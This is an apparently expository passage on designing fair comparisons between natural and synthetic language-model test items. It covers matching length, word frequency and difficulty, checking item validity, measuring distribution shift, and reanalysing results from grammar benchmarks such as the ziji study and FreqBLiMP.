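Both versions of an item should require the same kind of answer and be graded by the same rule. The rules can easily end up different when different people or programs make the two sets. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) describe a system that reads sentences from language learners, names the grammar concepts in them and marks the exact words (the "span") where each concept appears. They tested one model with 0.8 billion parameters on 2,977 real utterances and on 200 that GPT-5.5 wrote and labelled. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's marks that were right with the share of the right marks that it found.

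| | Real utterances | Synthetic utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Right concept | 92.58 | 93.50 |
| Span overlaps the target by at least half | 94.53 | 93.75 |
| Span matches the target exactly | 87.61 | 62.92 |

The last row shows a 25-point drop on synthetic text, but the model named the concepts and found roughly the right words about as well as before. GPT-5.5 had followed different rules about where a span starts and ends (say, whether to mark "has went" or "she has went"), and Celikik and colleagues consider the drop consistent with that mismatch. When a score falls sharply under strict scoring but not under lenient scoring, there is good reason to suspect the labels.

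A mismatch of this kind can also make the gap grow with model size. Suppose the two marking rules disagree on 25% of items. A small model that follows the natural rule 60% of the time will score about 45% on the synthetic set, and a large model that follows it 90% of the time will score about 67.5%. The gap rises from 15 points to 22.5, although neither model finds the synthetic text any harder. The large model loses more points because more of its answers are right under the natural rule but marked wrong under the synthetic one. The ratio of natural to synthetic accuracy is 1.33 for both models, so if the gap widens in points while this ratio stays constant, the researcher should recheck the labels.

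### Pairing the items

Each synthetic item needs a natural counterpart that tests the same thing. The *ziji* comparison in the first section lacked these pairs. Without them, the natural set may happen to contain easier topics or constructions, and the gap will change with each new sample of items.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If a model scores about 75% on 1,000 natural items and 1,000 unrelated synthetic ones, the standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points. If the items are paired and the model gets exactly one version right in 20% of pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. The difference in the gap between two model sizes is noisier because it combines the errors of two estimates. If the two models' errors are unrelated, its 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 1,000 pairs and about 12 points with 100, so a study with 100 pairs could miss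 all but a very large effect of model size.

### Matching length

Model-written questions are often longer than human ones, and the extra words can help the model being tested. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions from documents, then tested models on the questions without showing them the documents. They compared the results with scores on human-written questions from twelve datasets. A model had reworded most of these human-written questions so that they made sense on their own.

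When five models contributed multiple-choice questions, the synthetic and human sets ranked the tested models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%, and accuracy on them had a correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy on the human questions, compared with 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick's.

The overlong questions raised the scores of smaller models in particular. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the added detail gives a model more to match against text it saw in training. Stronger models also have less room to improve. Whatever the reason, overlong questions alone could produce a gap that grows with model size. For example, if synthetic text lowers every model's score by 5 points on properly matched items, a small model might drop from 60% to 55% and a large one from 85% to 80%. If the synthetic questions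 are then made too long, and this adds 12 points to the small model's synthetic score and 2 points to the large model's, the gap becomes −7 points for the small model and +3 for the large one. The gap now grows by 10 points and changes sign between the two models solely because of question length, even though this is one of the patterns that no change of measurement scale can remove.

To make the test sets comparable, researchers can match token counts within each pair and cut details that narrow down the answer. If some lengths must differ, they can check whether the gap between natural and synthetic scores still grows with model size among pairs of nearly equal length.

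### Matching word frequency

Rare words can make a grammar item harder even when the rule it tests is simple. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, cite earlier tests of subject-verb agreement in which models got 100% of the items with "is" right but only about 60% of those with rarer verbs such as "swims". If templates use rarer words than web sentences do, the templates will seem hard, and the gap between natural and synthetic scores will probably narrow as larger models learn those words. More common words in the templates will help small models more than larger ones, so the gap will seem to grow with model size.

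Padovani and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared models trained on English speech to children with models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Among their GPT-2-style models, the one trained on child-directed speech did better on one grammar test (76% to 69%) and worse on another (60% to 71%). The tests cover different constructions, which explains part of the reversal, but the researchers also suspected vocabulary. They therefore designed FIT-CLAMS, a set of agreement items with controlled word frequencies, in four steps:

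1. Keep only words that occur in both training texts, so that every model has seen them.
2. From these, select animate nouns and present-tense verbs that occur in both singular and plural.
3. Sort the nouns and verbs into ten frequency bins, then pick one noun and one verb from each bin by hand so that they make sense together.
4. Build the minimal pairs from these words.

They did this twice, once with the frequencies from each training text. The bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If counts run from 1 to 10,000, each bin has limits about 2.5 times those of the bin before. Bins of equal width would put almost every word in the lowest one, because most words are rare.

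"Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the child-directed speech and 5 times in the Wikipedia sample, while "resident" occurs 6 and 304 times. A test item containing "daddy" therefore tests agreement with a familiar noun for the model trained on child-directed speech, but with a very rare noun for the model trained on Wikipedia.

Word counts should come from the tested model's own training data or, if that isn't public, from a large open web corpus. The critical words in the natural and synthetic versions should come from the same frequency bins. This controls only for the frequency of individual words. For example, the FIT-CLAMS sentence "the daddy that hates the friends thinks" combines common words in an unlikely way. To test whether odd combinations make templates hard, researchers should leave them in and measure them. Ruling out that explanation requires matching the frequencies of word pairs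 as well.

### Matching difficulty

Difficulty is the hardest property to match because the tested models' own scores can't be used to match it. If a researcher keeps only the pairs on which those models do equally well, the gap between natural and synthetic text disappears by construction. It is better to match on features of the task, such as the number of reasoning steps or the distance between a subject and its verb, or on how often people answer correctly.

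*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) shows how much difficulty can differ between questions that follow the same guidelines. The study used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic. Crowdworkers wrote the original questions for these tests, so the study compares human-written with model-written questions, not web text with synthetic text. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and token F1, which measures overlap with the right answer, for DROP.

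| | CondaQA original | CondaQA generated | DROP original | DROP generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, though Llama only barely on CondaQA. GPT-4-Turbo gained no more than the others from questions it had written itself, so familiarity with its own style is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher scores. The ranking of the models also changed. A stricter CondaQA score gives a model credit only if it answers a question correctly for the original passage and for three edited versions of it. On this score, Llama was the best of the five models on the original sets of four passages (51.2%) but the worst on the generated sets (36.4%).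 There were only 44 generated sets, so this reversal could be partly due to chance.

The 17-to-24-point differences on DROP are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original questions in this comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the wider DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues used only originals for which people had also written a harder, edited version, and these originals were unusually difficult for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. DROP's creators had also required that an older model, BiDAF, fail on each question, while the generated questions had no such filter. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the originals were selected rather than from who wrote them.

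Length alone doesn't explain which questions are easier either. In CondaQA, the generated questions were easier and shorter, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human ones, but in Majurski and Matuszek's study the longer questions were easier. Extra words can add a condition that the model has to reason about, or they can give away part of the answer. Matching token counts is therefore necessary, but someone also has to read the questions to see what the extra words do.

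These models come from several families and differ in much more than size, so the results are not direct evidence about scale. But they show that if synthetic items are easier, a researcher could mistake the lower difficulty for a benefit of synthetic text.

### Having people check the items

People need to check that each item tests what it should and has one right answer. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that crowdworkers had received, at most 25% of its CondaQA questions were valid in small trials. After several rounds of new prompts and automatic filters, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Edits to the CondaQA passages were valid more often, at 89% to 98%.

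The researchers also asked 16 specialists in language technology to compare generated items with originals. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The generated questions were judged valid at least as often as the human-written ones but were still easier for the models, so difficulty has to be checked separately from validity.

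Gill and colleagues removed ambiguous questions by having three people answer each generated item and keeping only those on which at least two agreed. Skipping this step leaves wrong or unanswerable items in the test. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions that a model had written from textbooks and found 111 fully correct. One of the faulty ones asked about "the descriptions provided", which the tested model would never see. If the faulty 7.5% always count as failures, a model that would otherwise score 60% loses 4.5 points, and one that would score 95% loses about 7. Like the mismatched marking rules, these items make the gap between natural and synthetic scores grow with ability. Human-written tests contain errors too, so the same people should check both sets.

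A fault in generation can do far more damage. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, tested how well language models can pick the correct one of two answers. The English pairs came from an existing dataset, while the model DeepSeek wrote both answers for the Turkish pairs. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish. The gap first appeared with 50 Turkish items and held with 500. It also fitted what was known about GLM's training, which is mostly in Chinese and English. When a different model wrote the Turkish items, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which looked like evidence of an interaction between the judge and the writer.

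Ballı then read some of the items. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens. Of the supposedly wrong answers, 81% were the start of a chatty phrase such as "of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer and the rest were fragments. Once the setting was corrected, the wrong answers' average length rose from 2 words to 20 and GLM's accuracy on a new set of 80 items was 100%, so the whole effect had come from the broken items.

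More data could not have revealed this, because the fault was the same in every sample. The fault also distorted another result, though it did not create it. DeepSeek, acting as a judge, chose between a plain answer and the same answer with a bullet point in front. In Turkish, it picked the bulleted version 43% of the time for answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more. An unnoticed difference in length can therefore reverse a preference as well as exaggerate it.

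Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating anything. To have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p of them is faulty, one has to read

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

items. For 99% confidence, that is 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are and 90 if only 5% are. Reading 20 items will thus catch a broken pipeline but can easily miss a small share of bad items. Researchers should also report the average length for each condition and the share of items that are copies or fragments.

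Edited text is easier to check. Ballı used a program to change the first number in 50 Turkish sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20 of them without reporting it. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 skipped edits. This comparison shows only whether the text changed, not whether the new sentence makes sense or its answer key is still right.

### Measuring the shift that remains

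Even well-matched sets will differ somewhat. The simplest way to measure the difference is to compare how often each word occurs, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln[P(w)/Q(w)]

The KL divergence between the word frequencies of two test sets is the sum of P(w) × ln(P(w)/Q(w)) over all words, where P(w) is the share of word w in one set, say the synthetic one, and Q(w) is its share in the other. A word that makes up 2% of the synthetic text and 1% of the natural text contributes 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. The divergence is zero if every word has the same share in both sets. Swapping the sets can change the result, so a report should state which one is P. A word that appears in the first set but not the second makes the divergence infinite, so researchers usually add a small count to every word or leave out rare ones.

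A KL value is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained monitoring tools on model-written messages and measured how far its test sets were from that text, using the 5,000 most frequent tokens. Held-out messages from the same generator had a divergence of 0.02, while six outside datasets ranged from 0.82 to 2.50. One of the six was also synthetic, but its divergence of 2.11 was higher than that of four of the five natural sets. It covered the use of software tools, a subject missing from the training messages. KL therefore reflects topic as well as the source of the text. It also doesn't measure difficulty, since conversations between doctors and patients had the highest divergence but the lowest perplexity.

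Word counts also ignore word order, so a shuffled text has a divergence of zero from the original. To detect differences in grammar and style, a researcher can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on items it has not seen. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that the classifier rates a random synthetic item as more likely to be synthetic than a random natural one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect separation.

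Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried several ways of generating text that resembles a given natural set. A classifier based on word counts separated GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 76.2%, helped by words like "remarkable" and "moreover". A tiny GPT-2-style model, which also uses word order, reached 99.0%, so word counts alone greatly understated the difference. The best method was to train a model on similar text and have it continue short passages from the originals. The AUCs for these continuations were 50.0% and 52.2%, which made them almost indistinguishable from the natural text.

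A natural baseline is needed here too. When Zhao and colleagues split one blogger's posts at random into two sets, the small classifier still separated them with an AUC of 52% to 59%, because each post has its own subject. If items are paired, both versions of an item must go into either the classifier's training set or its test set. Otherwise the classifier may learn to associate a topic with natural text and then misclassify the synthetic version, which makes the sets look more alike than they are.

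A test set can still be usable if the AUC is high, because a classifier might recognise every paraphrase by the word "moreover" even if that word makes no item harder. But a high AUC means that a model could recognise the synthetic items too. A useful check is to sort the pairs by how confidently the classifier separates them. If the gap grows with model size only among the easily separated pairs, some feature of the text's form is probably responsible.

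### Machine-written text as a control

Synthetic text can also serve as a control that a model cannot have seen in training. If the model predicts the web originals better than newly written versions, it may have memorised the originals. This reasoning can fail, because models also predict machine-written text well.

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, demonstrated the problem using membership-inference tests, which guess whether a passage was in a model's training data. Most of these tests treat a low value of some form of loss as a sign of training. The researchers applied them to the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, using Wikipedia passages from its training data and others from outside it. With human-written outside passages, the loss-based test had an AUC of 0.66, so it ranked a training passage above an outside one about two times in three.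 When Llama 3.1 wrote the outside passages, the AUC fell to 0.20, so in 80% of comparisons the test rated the outside passage as more likely to be training data.

The effect was weaker for text from GPT-3.5, with an AUC of 0.39. Results were more mixed on scientific papers, where the loss-based test stayed above 0.5 for text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A test that divides the loss by how well the text compresses also stayed above 0.5 with every generator, though the researchers do not know why. So the error is common, but its size depends on the test, the topic and the generator.

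Model-written paraphrases are easy to predict for a reason other than memorisation, so a lower loss on them is not evidence of contamination. A model can also have memorised the web originals and still show no lower loss on them than on the paraphrases. A safer control is human-written text from the same source that was certainly not in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues offer a partial correction. They train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the tested model's loss and similar signals. If the second classifier separates the two sets better, the added signals contain information that the wording does not. The AUC rose from 53.8% to 55.6% on blog posts that a model had trained on, but only from 53.8% to 53.9% on posts it had not seen. The method can correct for a small shift but not for a badly matched control. It worked with the near-identical continuations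 but failed with GPT-4's paraphrases, because the wording alone identified the source almost every time and the other signals could not improve the result.

### One item in four versions

A comparison of web text with a template changes several things at once. The wording is new, a program has produced it, and it follows a fixed frame. Two intermediate versions make it possible to separate these changes. Here is an invented item for subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "were" to "was":

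| Version | Sentence | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Web original | When we got back to the lake, the keys to the cabin were gone. | |
| Human paraphrase | By the time we reached the lake, the keys to the cabin were gone. | New wording |
| Model paraphrase | After we had returned to the lake, the keys to the cabin were gone. | A model did the rewording |
| Template | The man said that at the lake the keys to the cabin were gone. | A fixed frame replaces free wording |

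All four sentences have 14 words, the same subject and verb, and the same distracting noun ("cabin") between them. The wording varies before the verb because most language models process text from left to right, so changes after the verb would not affect the model's choice between "were" and "was". Keeping the second half constant makes the comparison more controlled but probably also makes the effect smaller, so a further set could reword whole sentences.

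The human paraphrase is included to show the effect of rewording without a program, though it is not strictly natural text because someone wrote it for the test. The model paraphrases should come from at least two generators, one small and one large, preferably from outside the family being tested. People who do not know the source of each sentence should check all four versions. The tested models should come from a single family, differ only in number of parameters, and be trained on the same tokens.

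The differences between successive versions add up to the full gap between web originals and templates. Suppose a small model scores 74% on the originals, 73% on the human paraphrases, 75% on the model paraphrases and 68% on the templates, while a large model scores 92%, 88%, 89% and 80%. The full gap is 6 points for the small model and 12 for the large one. Of the 6 extra points, 3 come from the step between the originals and the human paraphrases, 1 from the step to the model paraphrases and 2 from the step to the templates. Half of the increase would then have nothing to do with synthetic text, because people wrote both the originals and the human paraphrases. That half would suggest that the larger model benefits from the exact wording of the originals, perhaps because it has memorised some of them.

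Establishing this would take many items. With 1,000 items and the error rates assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is larger than any of the three components. Halving that margin would take about 4,000 items.

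## Natural and synthetic sentences in tests of grammar

Researchers have tested models of different sizes on natural and synthetic grammar items, but apparently never on matched pairs. Yang's study of *ziji* is the closest work, because its published scores are detailed enough to calculate the gap between natural and synthetic items for small and large models of the same family.

### Scoring a minimal pair

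The tester compares the probabilities of two sentences by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each. The table shows this calculation for "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Token | Probability (acceptable) | Logarithm | Probability (unacceptable) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
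| cats | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Tim | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.0003 | −8.11 |
| Total | | −26.06 | | −27.04 |

The model passes by 0.98, although "Tim" was slightly more probable after the wrong verb.

Some testers instead compare perplexities, which average over tokens. Here the acceptable sentence has a perplexity of 676 and the unacceptable one 863, so the model still passes. But if the tokeniser split "annoys" into two tokens with the same combined probability, the unacceptable sentence would have five tokens and a perplexity of 223, and the model would fail. The choice of score can therefore change the result when the two sentences differ in length, as they do in many of Yang's synthetic pairs.

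### The *ziji* study

Yang tested 21 models on 240 synthetic sentences and 320 natural ones from a Chinese corpus. Five constraints determine who "self" refers to. Each row below is based on 40 synthetic and 40 natural sentences, and the model scores are averages over all 21 models. The remaining sentences had other uses, such as showing which reading a model picks when both are possible.

| Constraint | Example and correct reading | Synthetic (%) | Natural (%) | Gap (points) |
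|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | "She knows that I trust self" (I) | 41.3 | 65.5 | 24.2 |
| Animacy | "She knows that the letter exposes self" (she) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 1.9 |
| Reflexive verb | "She knows that he is reflecting on self" (he) | 40.2 | 65.0 | 24.8 |
| Non-reflexive verb | "He knows that she is escaping self" (he) | 70.5 | 74.8 | 4.3 |
| Subject orientation | "She gave him self's book" (she) | 50.5 | 69.6 | 19.1 |

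Native speakers averaged 95.5% on the synthetic sentences and 99.0% on the natural ones, so the natural sentences were slightly easier for people too. The score tables contain three exceptions to Yang's statement that all the models did better on natural data, and two of them are small versions or variants of GPT-2.

The next table gives the average over the five constraints for pairs of models from the same family. In each cell, the smaller model comes first.

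| Family | Parameters | Synthetic (%) | Natural (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERT | 102M → 325M | 59.5 → 61.5 | 77.0 → 87.0 | 17.5 → 25.5 |
| PERT | 102M → 325M | 56.0 → 49.0 | 70.0 → 65.0 | 14.0 → 16.0 |
| XLM-R | 125M → 355M | 56.0 → 55.5 | 70.0 → 79.5 | 14.0 → 24.0 |
| mT5 | 300M → 1.2B | 29.0 → 40.0 | 39.5 → 84.0 | 10.5 → 44.0 |
| GPT-2 | 345M → 1.5B | 62.0 → 70.0 | 67.0 → 75.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

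The gap widens in four families and stays the same in GPT-2. The pattern is nearly the same when the gap is measured in log-odds, with GPT-2 moving only from 0.22 to 0.25. Yang lists two more GPT-2 sizes, 117 and 762 million parameters, but the score tables label the other two models "distil" and "chinese", so it is unclear which label belongs to which size. Their gaps are −8.0 and −5.5 points. If they are the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, the gap in this family goes from negative to positive before levelling off.

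This gives only weak support to the claim that larger models lose more, because the numbers are noisy. For LERT and XLM-R, the change in the gap is roughly as large as its 95% margin of error, which is about 9 or 10 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. Only the change for mT5 is clearly beyond chance, but Yang lists twice as much training text for the large mT5 as for the small one.

The verb items also suggest a less interesting reason for the widening. Reflexive verbs require the nearer subject and non-reflexive verbs the farther one, so a model that always picks the same reading gets 100% on one constraint and 0% on the other. This is close to what happened on synthetic text, where the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 100% and 0%, and the large LERT scored 2.5% and 100%. Every model in the table above averaged between 47.5% and 60% across the two constraints on synthetic sentences,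 whatever its size. On natural sentences, the smaller models averaged between 53% and 76%, and the larger ones between 68% and 88%.

On these items, the gap mostly depends on the natural score, because the synthetic score stays near chance. The larger models improved little on synthetic verb items, but they did not get worse. The cause could be the synthetic sentences or the way Yang turned them into a test.

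### Two test formats

Yang used the "if ... then" frame only for the synthetic items because natural sentences sounded odd in it. For example, the synthetic sentence "If she knew that he flattered self, then he flattered her" is paired with a version ending in "himself". The natural items instead replace *ziji* ("self") with an explicit word.

The two formats are different tasks. In the synthetic format, the model must interpret *ziji* and apply that reading in a second clause. In the natural format, the ambiguous word is usually gone, and the model only has to pick the explicit word that fits the sentence. "The plague is threatening itself" is an odd sentence, so a model could reject it without having learned the rule for *ziji*.

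The answer choices also differ in form. Most synthetic pairs contrast a bare pronoun with a longer "-self" word, while natural pairs usually contrast two "-self" words. A model that leans towards one form for any reason, including its length, would give the same reading on every synthetic verb item, which would produce the scores near 100% and 0%. Testing the synthetic sentences in the replacement format would show how much of the gap comes from the test format rather than the text, and would require no new sentences.

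Yang offers two other explanations for the gap and does not consider this one. Natural sentences may resemble the training text more closely, in which case the models have not learned the abstract rules. Or the natural sentences may have been in the training data, since most of them come from literature. Yang thinks the first is more likely for most models, because three that were trained on Wikipedia and other non-literary text still had gaps of 18.5 to 21 points. This is reasonable evidence that contamination does not explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from unfamiliar text or an unfamiliar test format.

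GPT-4o scored 68.5% on synthetic sentences and 99% on natural ones, and Yang suspects contamination. OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed for scoring, so Yang asked the model to choose between sentences A and B. Its synthetic score was 55.5% when the right answer was always A and 84% when it was always B, while its natural score barely changed (98% and 96.5%). The model was apparently unsure about the synthetic items and relied on position instead. Contamination could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by the natural items being easier. To guard against contamination, *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian test built from sentences in sources such as Wikipedia, discards pairs that a detection method flags as likely training data.

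### Natural, scrambled and templated English

Some older work keeps the test format constant. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes a 2018 study in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word in natural sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. This produced "nonce" sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The recurrent networks of the time, which read a sentence word by word, were only a little less accurate on the nonce sentences. Each nonce sentence has the same structure as its natural original, so the two text sources are well paired, but the study did not test the effect of model size.

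Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested two sizes of BERT, Base and Large, with about 110 and 340 million parameters. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so Goldberg hid the verb in each sentence and checked whether the model scored the correct form higher than the incorrect one, such as "have" over "has". The test sentences came from Wikipedia, the nonce set and templates.

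BERT-Base and BERT-Large both scored 97% on Wikipedia sentences with one distracting noun between subject and verb. On nonce sentences of the same kind, BERT-Base scored 81% and BERT-Large 75%, losses of 16 and 22 points. This is the most direct English evidence that a larger model loses more, but it is very weak. There were only 63 of these nonce sentences, so the two models' scores differed by about four sentences. On all 383 nonce sentences, BERT-Base scored 83% and BERT-Large 80%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

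Goldberg's Wikipedia and nonce items also came from different collections, and BERT's training text included Wikipedia. Some of the 97% could therefore reflect memorization of the passages, and both models scored too close to 100% on natural text to show much difference. On templated sentences, BERT-Base did better on seven of the 13 constructions, BERT-Large did better on four, and they tied on two. Goldberg concluded only that larger models are not necessarily better.

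Results from larger models suggest the opposite, though they come from a different kind of experiment. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) studies how models handle "impossible" languages, which break the constraints that make human languages learnable. It reports that models with billions of parameters were about three times less sensitive to low-level changes in the language. If this also holds for ordinary test sentences, changes to form should reduce larger models' performance less.

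*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent comparison, covering 77 open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. It tests them on 1,761 pairs of Quebec French sentences built for the study and on 255 French pairs from MultiBLiMP. Accuracy on the Quebec French pairs rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Scores on the two sets were strongly correlated, and models scored higher on the Quebec French pairs.

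This difference in scores does not show an advantage for natural text. Beauchemin and colleagues call their own set human-made and MultiBLiMP synthetic, but their set consists of examples that linguists wrote to illustrate rules on a government website, whereas MultiBLiMP was made by editing sentences from existing corpora. By the definitions used here, MultiBLiMP has the more natural acceptable sentences. The two tests also cover different parts of grammar, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the source of the text.

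The Dutch test BLiMP-NL is better suited to this comparison. According to the survey of such tests in *BLiMP-RO*, it has ten hand-written sentence pairs for each construction and 90 that were generated semi-automatically and checked by people. Scoring the two groups separately with models of several sizes from one family would show whether the generated pairs become relatively harder as models grow. The hand-written pairs were written for the test and are not web text, but both groups would cover the same grammar.

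### Replacing common words with rare ones

Part of any gap may come from how rare the words are. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites error rates above 30% on subject-verb agreement when a nonce sentence contains an uncommon verb. White and Arase (2026) tested the effect of word frequency on current models in *FreqBLiMP*. They generated three new sets of sentence pairs for all 67 BLiMP constructions, one with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, one with rare ones and one with very rare ones. Each set has 1,000 pairs per construction. They kept function words and names the same.

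White and Arase measured word rarity on the Zipf scale, where each point is a tenfold difference in frequency and 3 means about one occurrence per million words. Common words scored from 3.5 to 5.5 and very rare words from 1.2 to 2.2, or about 16 to 160 occurrences per billion words. BLiMP's vocabulary was too small for this, so they added words from dictionaries and labelled them with the properties the templates need, such as whether a noun is animate. For the passive, one pair with common words contrasts "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" with "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". A pair with very rare words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

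The sentences' average log-probability per word was 2.58 lower with the least common group of words than with the most common, which makes each word about 13 times less likely. Yet accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5 points from common to very rare words.

White and Arase scored the pairs in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences on their own, and again after a line stating that the sentence is acceptable. They also asked the model whether each sentence is acceptable and compared its probabilities of answering yes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from common to very rare words.

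| Model | Bare sentence | After a framing line | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.9 | −1.2 | −7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.9 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.4 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

With bare sentences, the larger model lost more from rare words in the Gemma and Qwen families and less in the Llama family. With the yes/no question, all three results reversed, although the smaller Gemma model was close to guessing on that test even with common words. With the framing line, the larger model lost less in every family. The differences are mostly a point or two and their direction can change with the method, which suggests that rare words don't consistently hurt larger models more.

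The results differ greatly between constructions. With bare sentences, accuracy on one type of passive fell from 80% to 66%, because the model has to know whether that particular verb can take an object. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose slightly, from 83% to 86%. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead the model. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb, and rare nouns weaken that effect. Rare words therefore seem to expose gaps in models' knowledge of individual words more than in their knowledge of general rules.

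Some of the losses came from flawed test items. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 constructions, including eight on which the models' performance had declined. On those eight, when the speakers made a choice, they picked the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. Their "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because they did not know the words.

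On the same items, the models' average yes/no accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The fall shrank by more than a third, to 4.2 points, when White and Arase kept only pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence. The smaller figure still doesn't isolate the effect, because the common and rare sentences were separate samples and the filter removed more of the rare ones. Both figures come from constructions chosen largely because models did worse on them, so they exceed the 1.5-point average.

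Using language models to do the checking would be cheaper but risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that if the checking models and the tested models prefer the same sentences, the check selects items on the outcome the benchmark is meant to measure. Checking only the synthetic half of a comparison this way would make the gap between natural and synthetic sentences look smaller than it is.

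*FreqBLiMP* varies the rarity of words but builds every sentence from a template. It therefore tests one component of the natural-synthetic gap, and it gives some evidence on another, the odd word combinations that templates produce. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the pairs in the original BLiMP and 86.3% of those in the very rare set, while accuracy was 3.7 points lower on the very rare set. Neither rarity nor odd combinations seem able to produce gaps of 14 to 25 points like those in the *ziji* study, unless Chinese models behave very differently or the constraint depends heavily on knowledge of particular verbs.

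### Sentences chosen to make models disagree

Researchers can also make synthetic sentences hard on purpose. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) looked for "controversial" pairs of sentences, where two models disagree about which sentence is more likely. They compared nine models, from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, and asked 100 English speakers which sentence they would be more likely to encounter. Neither sentence had to be ungrammatical, so the test measured agreement with people rather than knowledge of a grammar rule.

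On 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, two models chose the same sentence 84.5% of the time on average, and no model matched people's choices significantly better than another. Golan and colleagues then searched the Reddit sentences for 360 controversial pairs, ten for each of the 36 possible pairings of models. On these, the models differed clearly, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, came closest to people's choices.

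For the synthetic pairs, they started from a natural sentence and replaced words one at a time to make it as improbable as possible for one model, while keeping it at least as probable as the original for another. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rated as very unlikely and another model, ELECTRA, did not. The models' scores differed more on these pairs, and the weakest three scored far below 50%. Even GPT-2, the best model, gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a much higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", which all ten people shown the pair preferred.

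People usually chose a natural sentence over its synthetic version, even where a strong model had rated the synthetic one at least as likely. All nine models scored below chance on these comparisons. These scores are weak evidence of a general failure on synthetic text, because the search had selected sentences that a model was likely to rate too highly. The same procedure would expose weaknesses in a model of any size.

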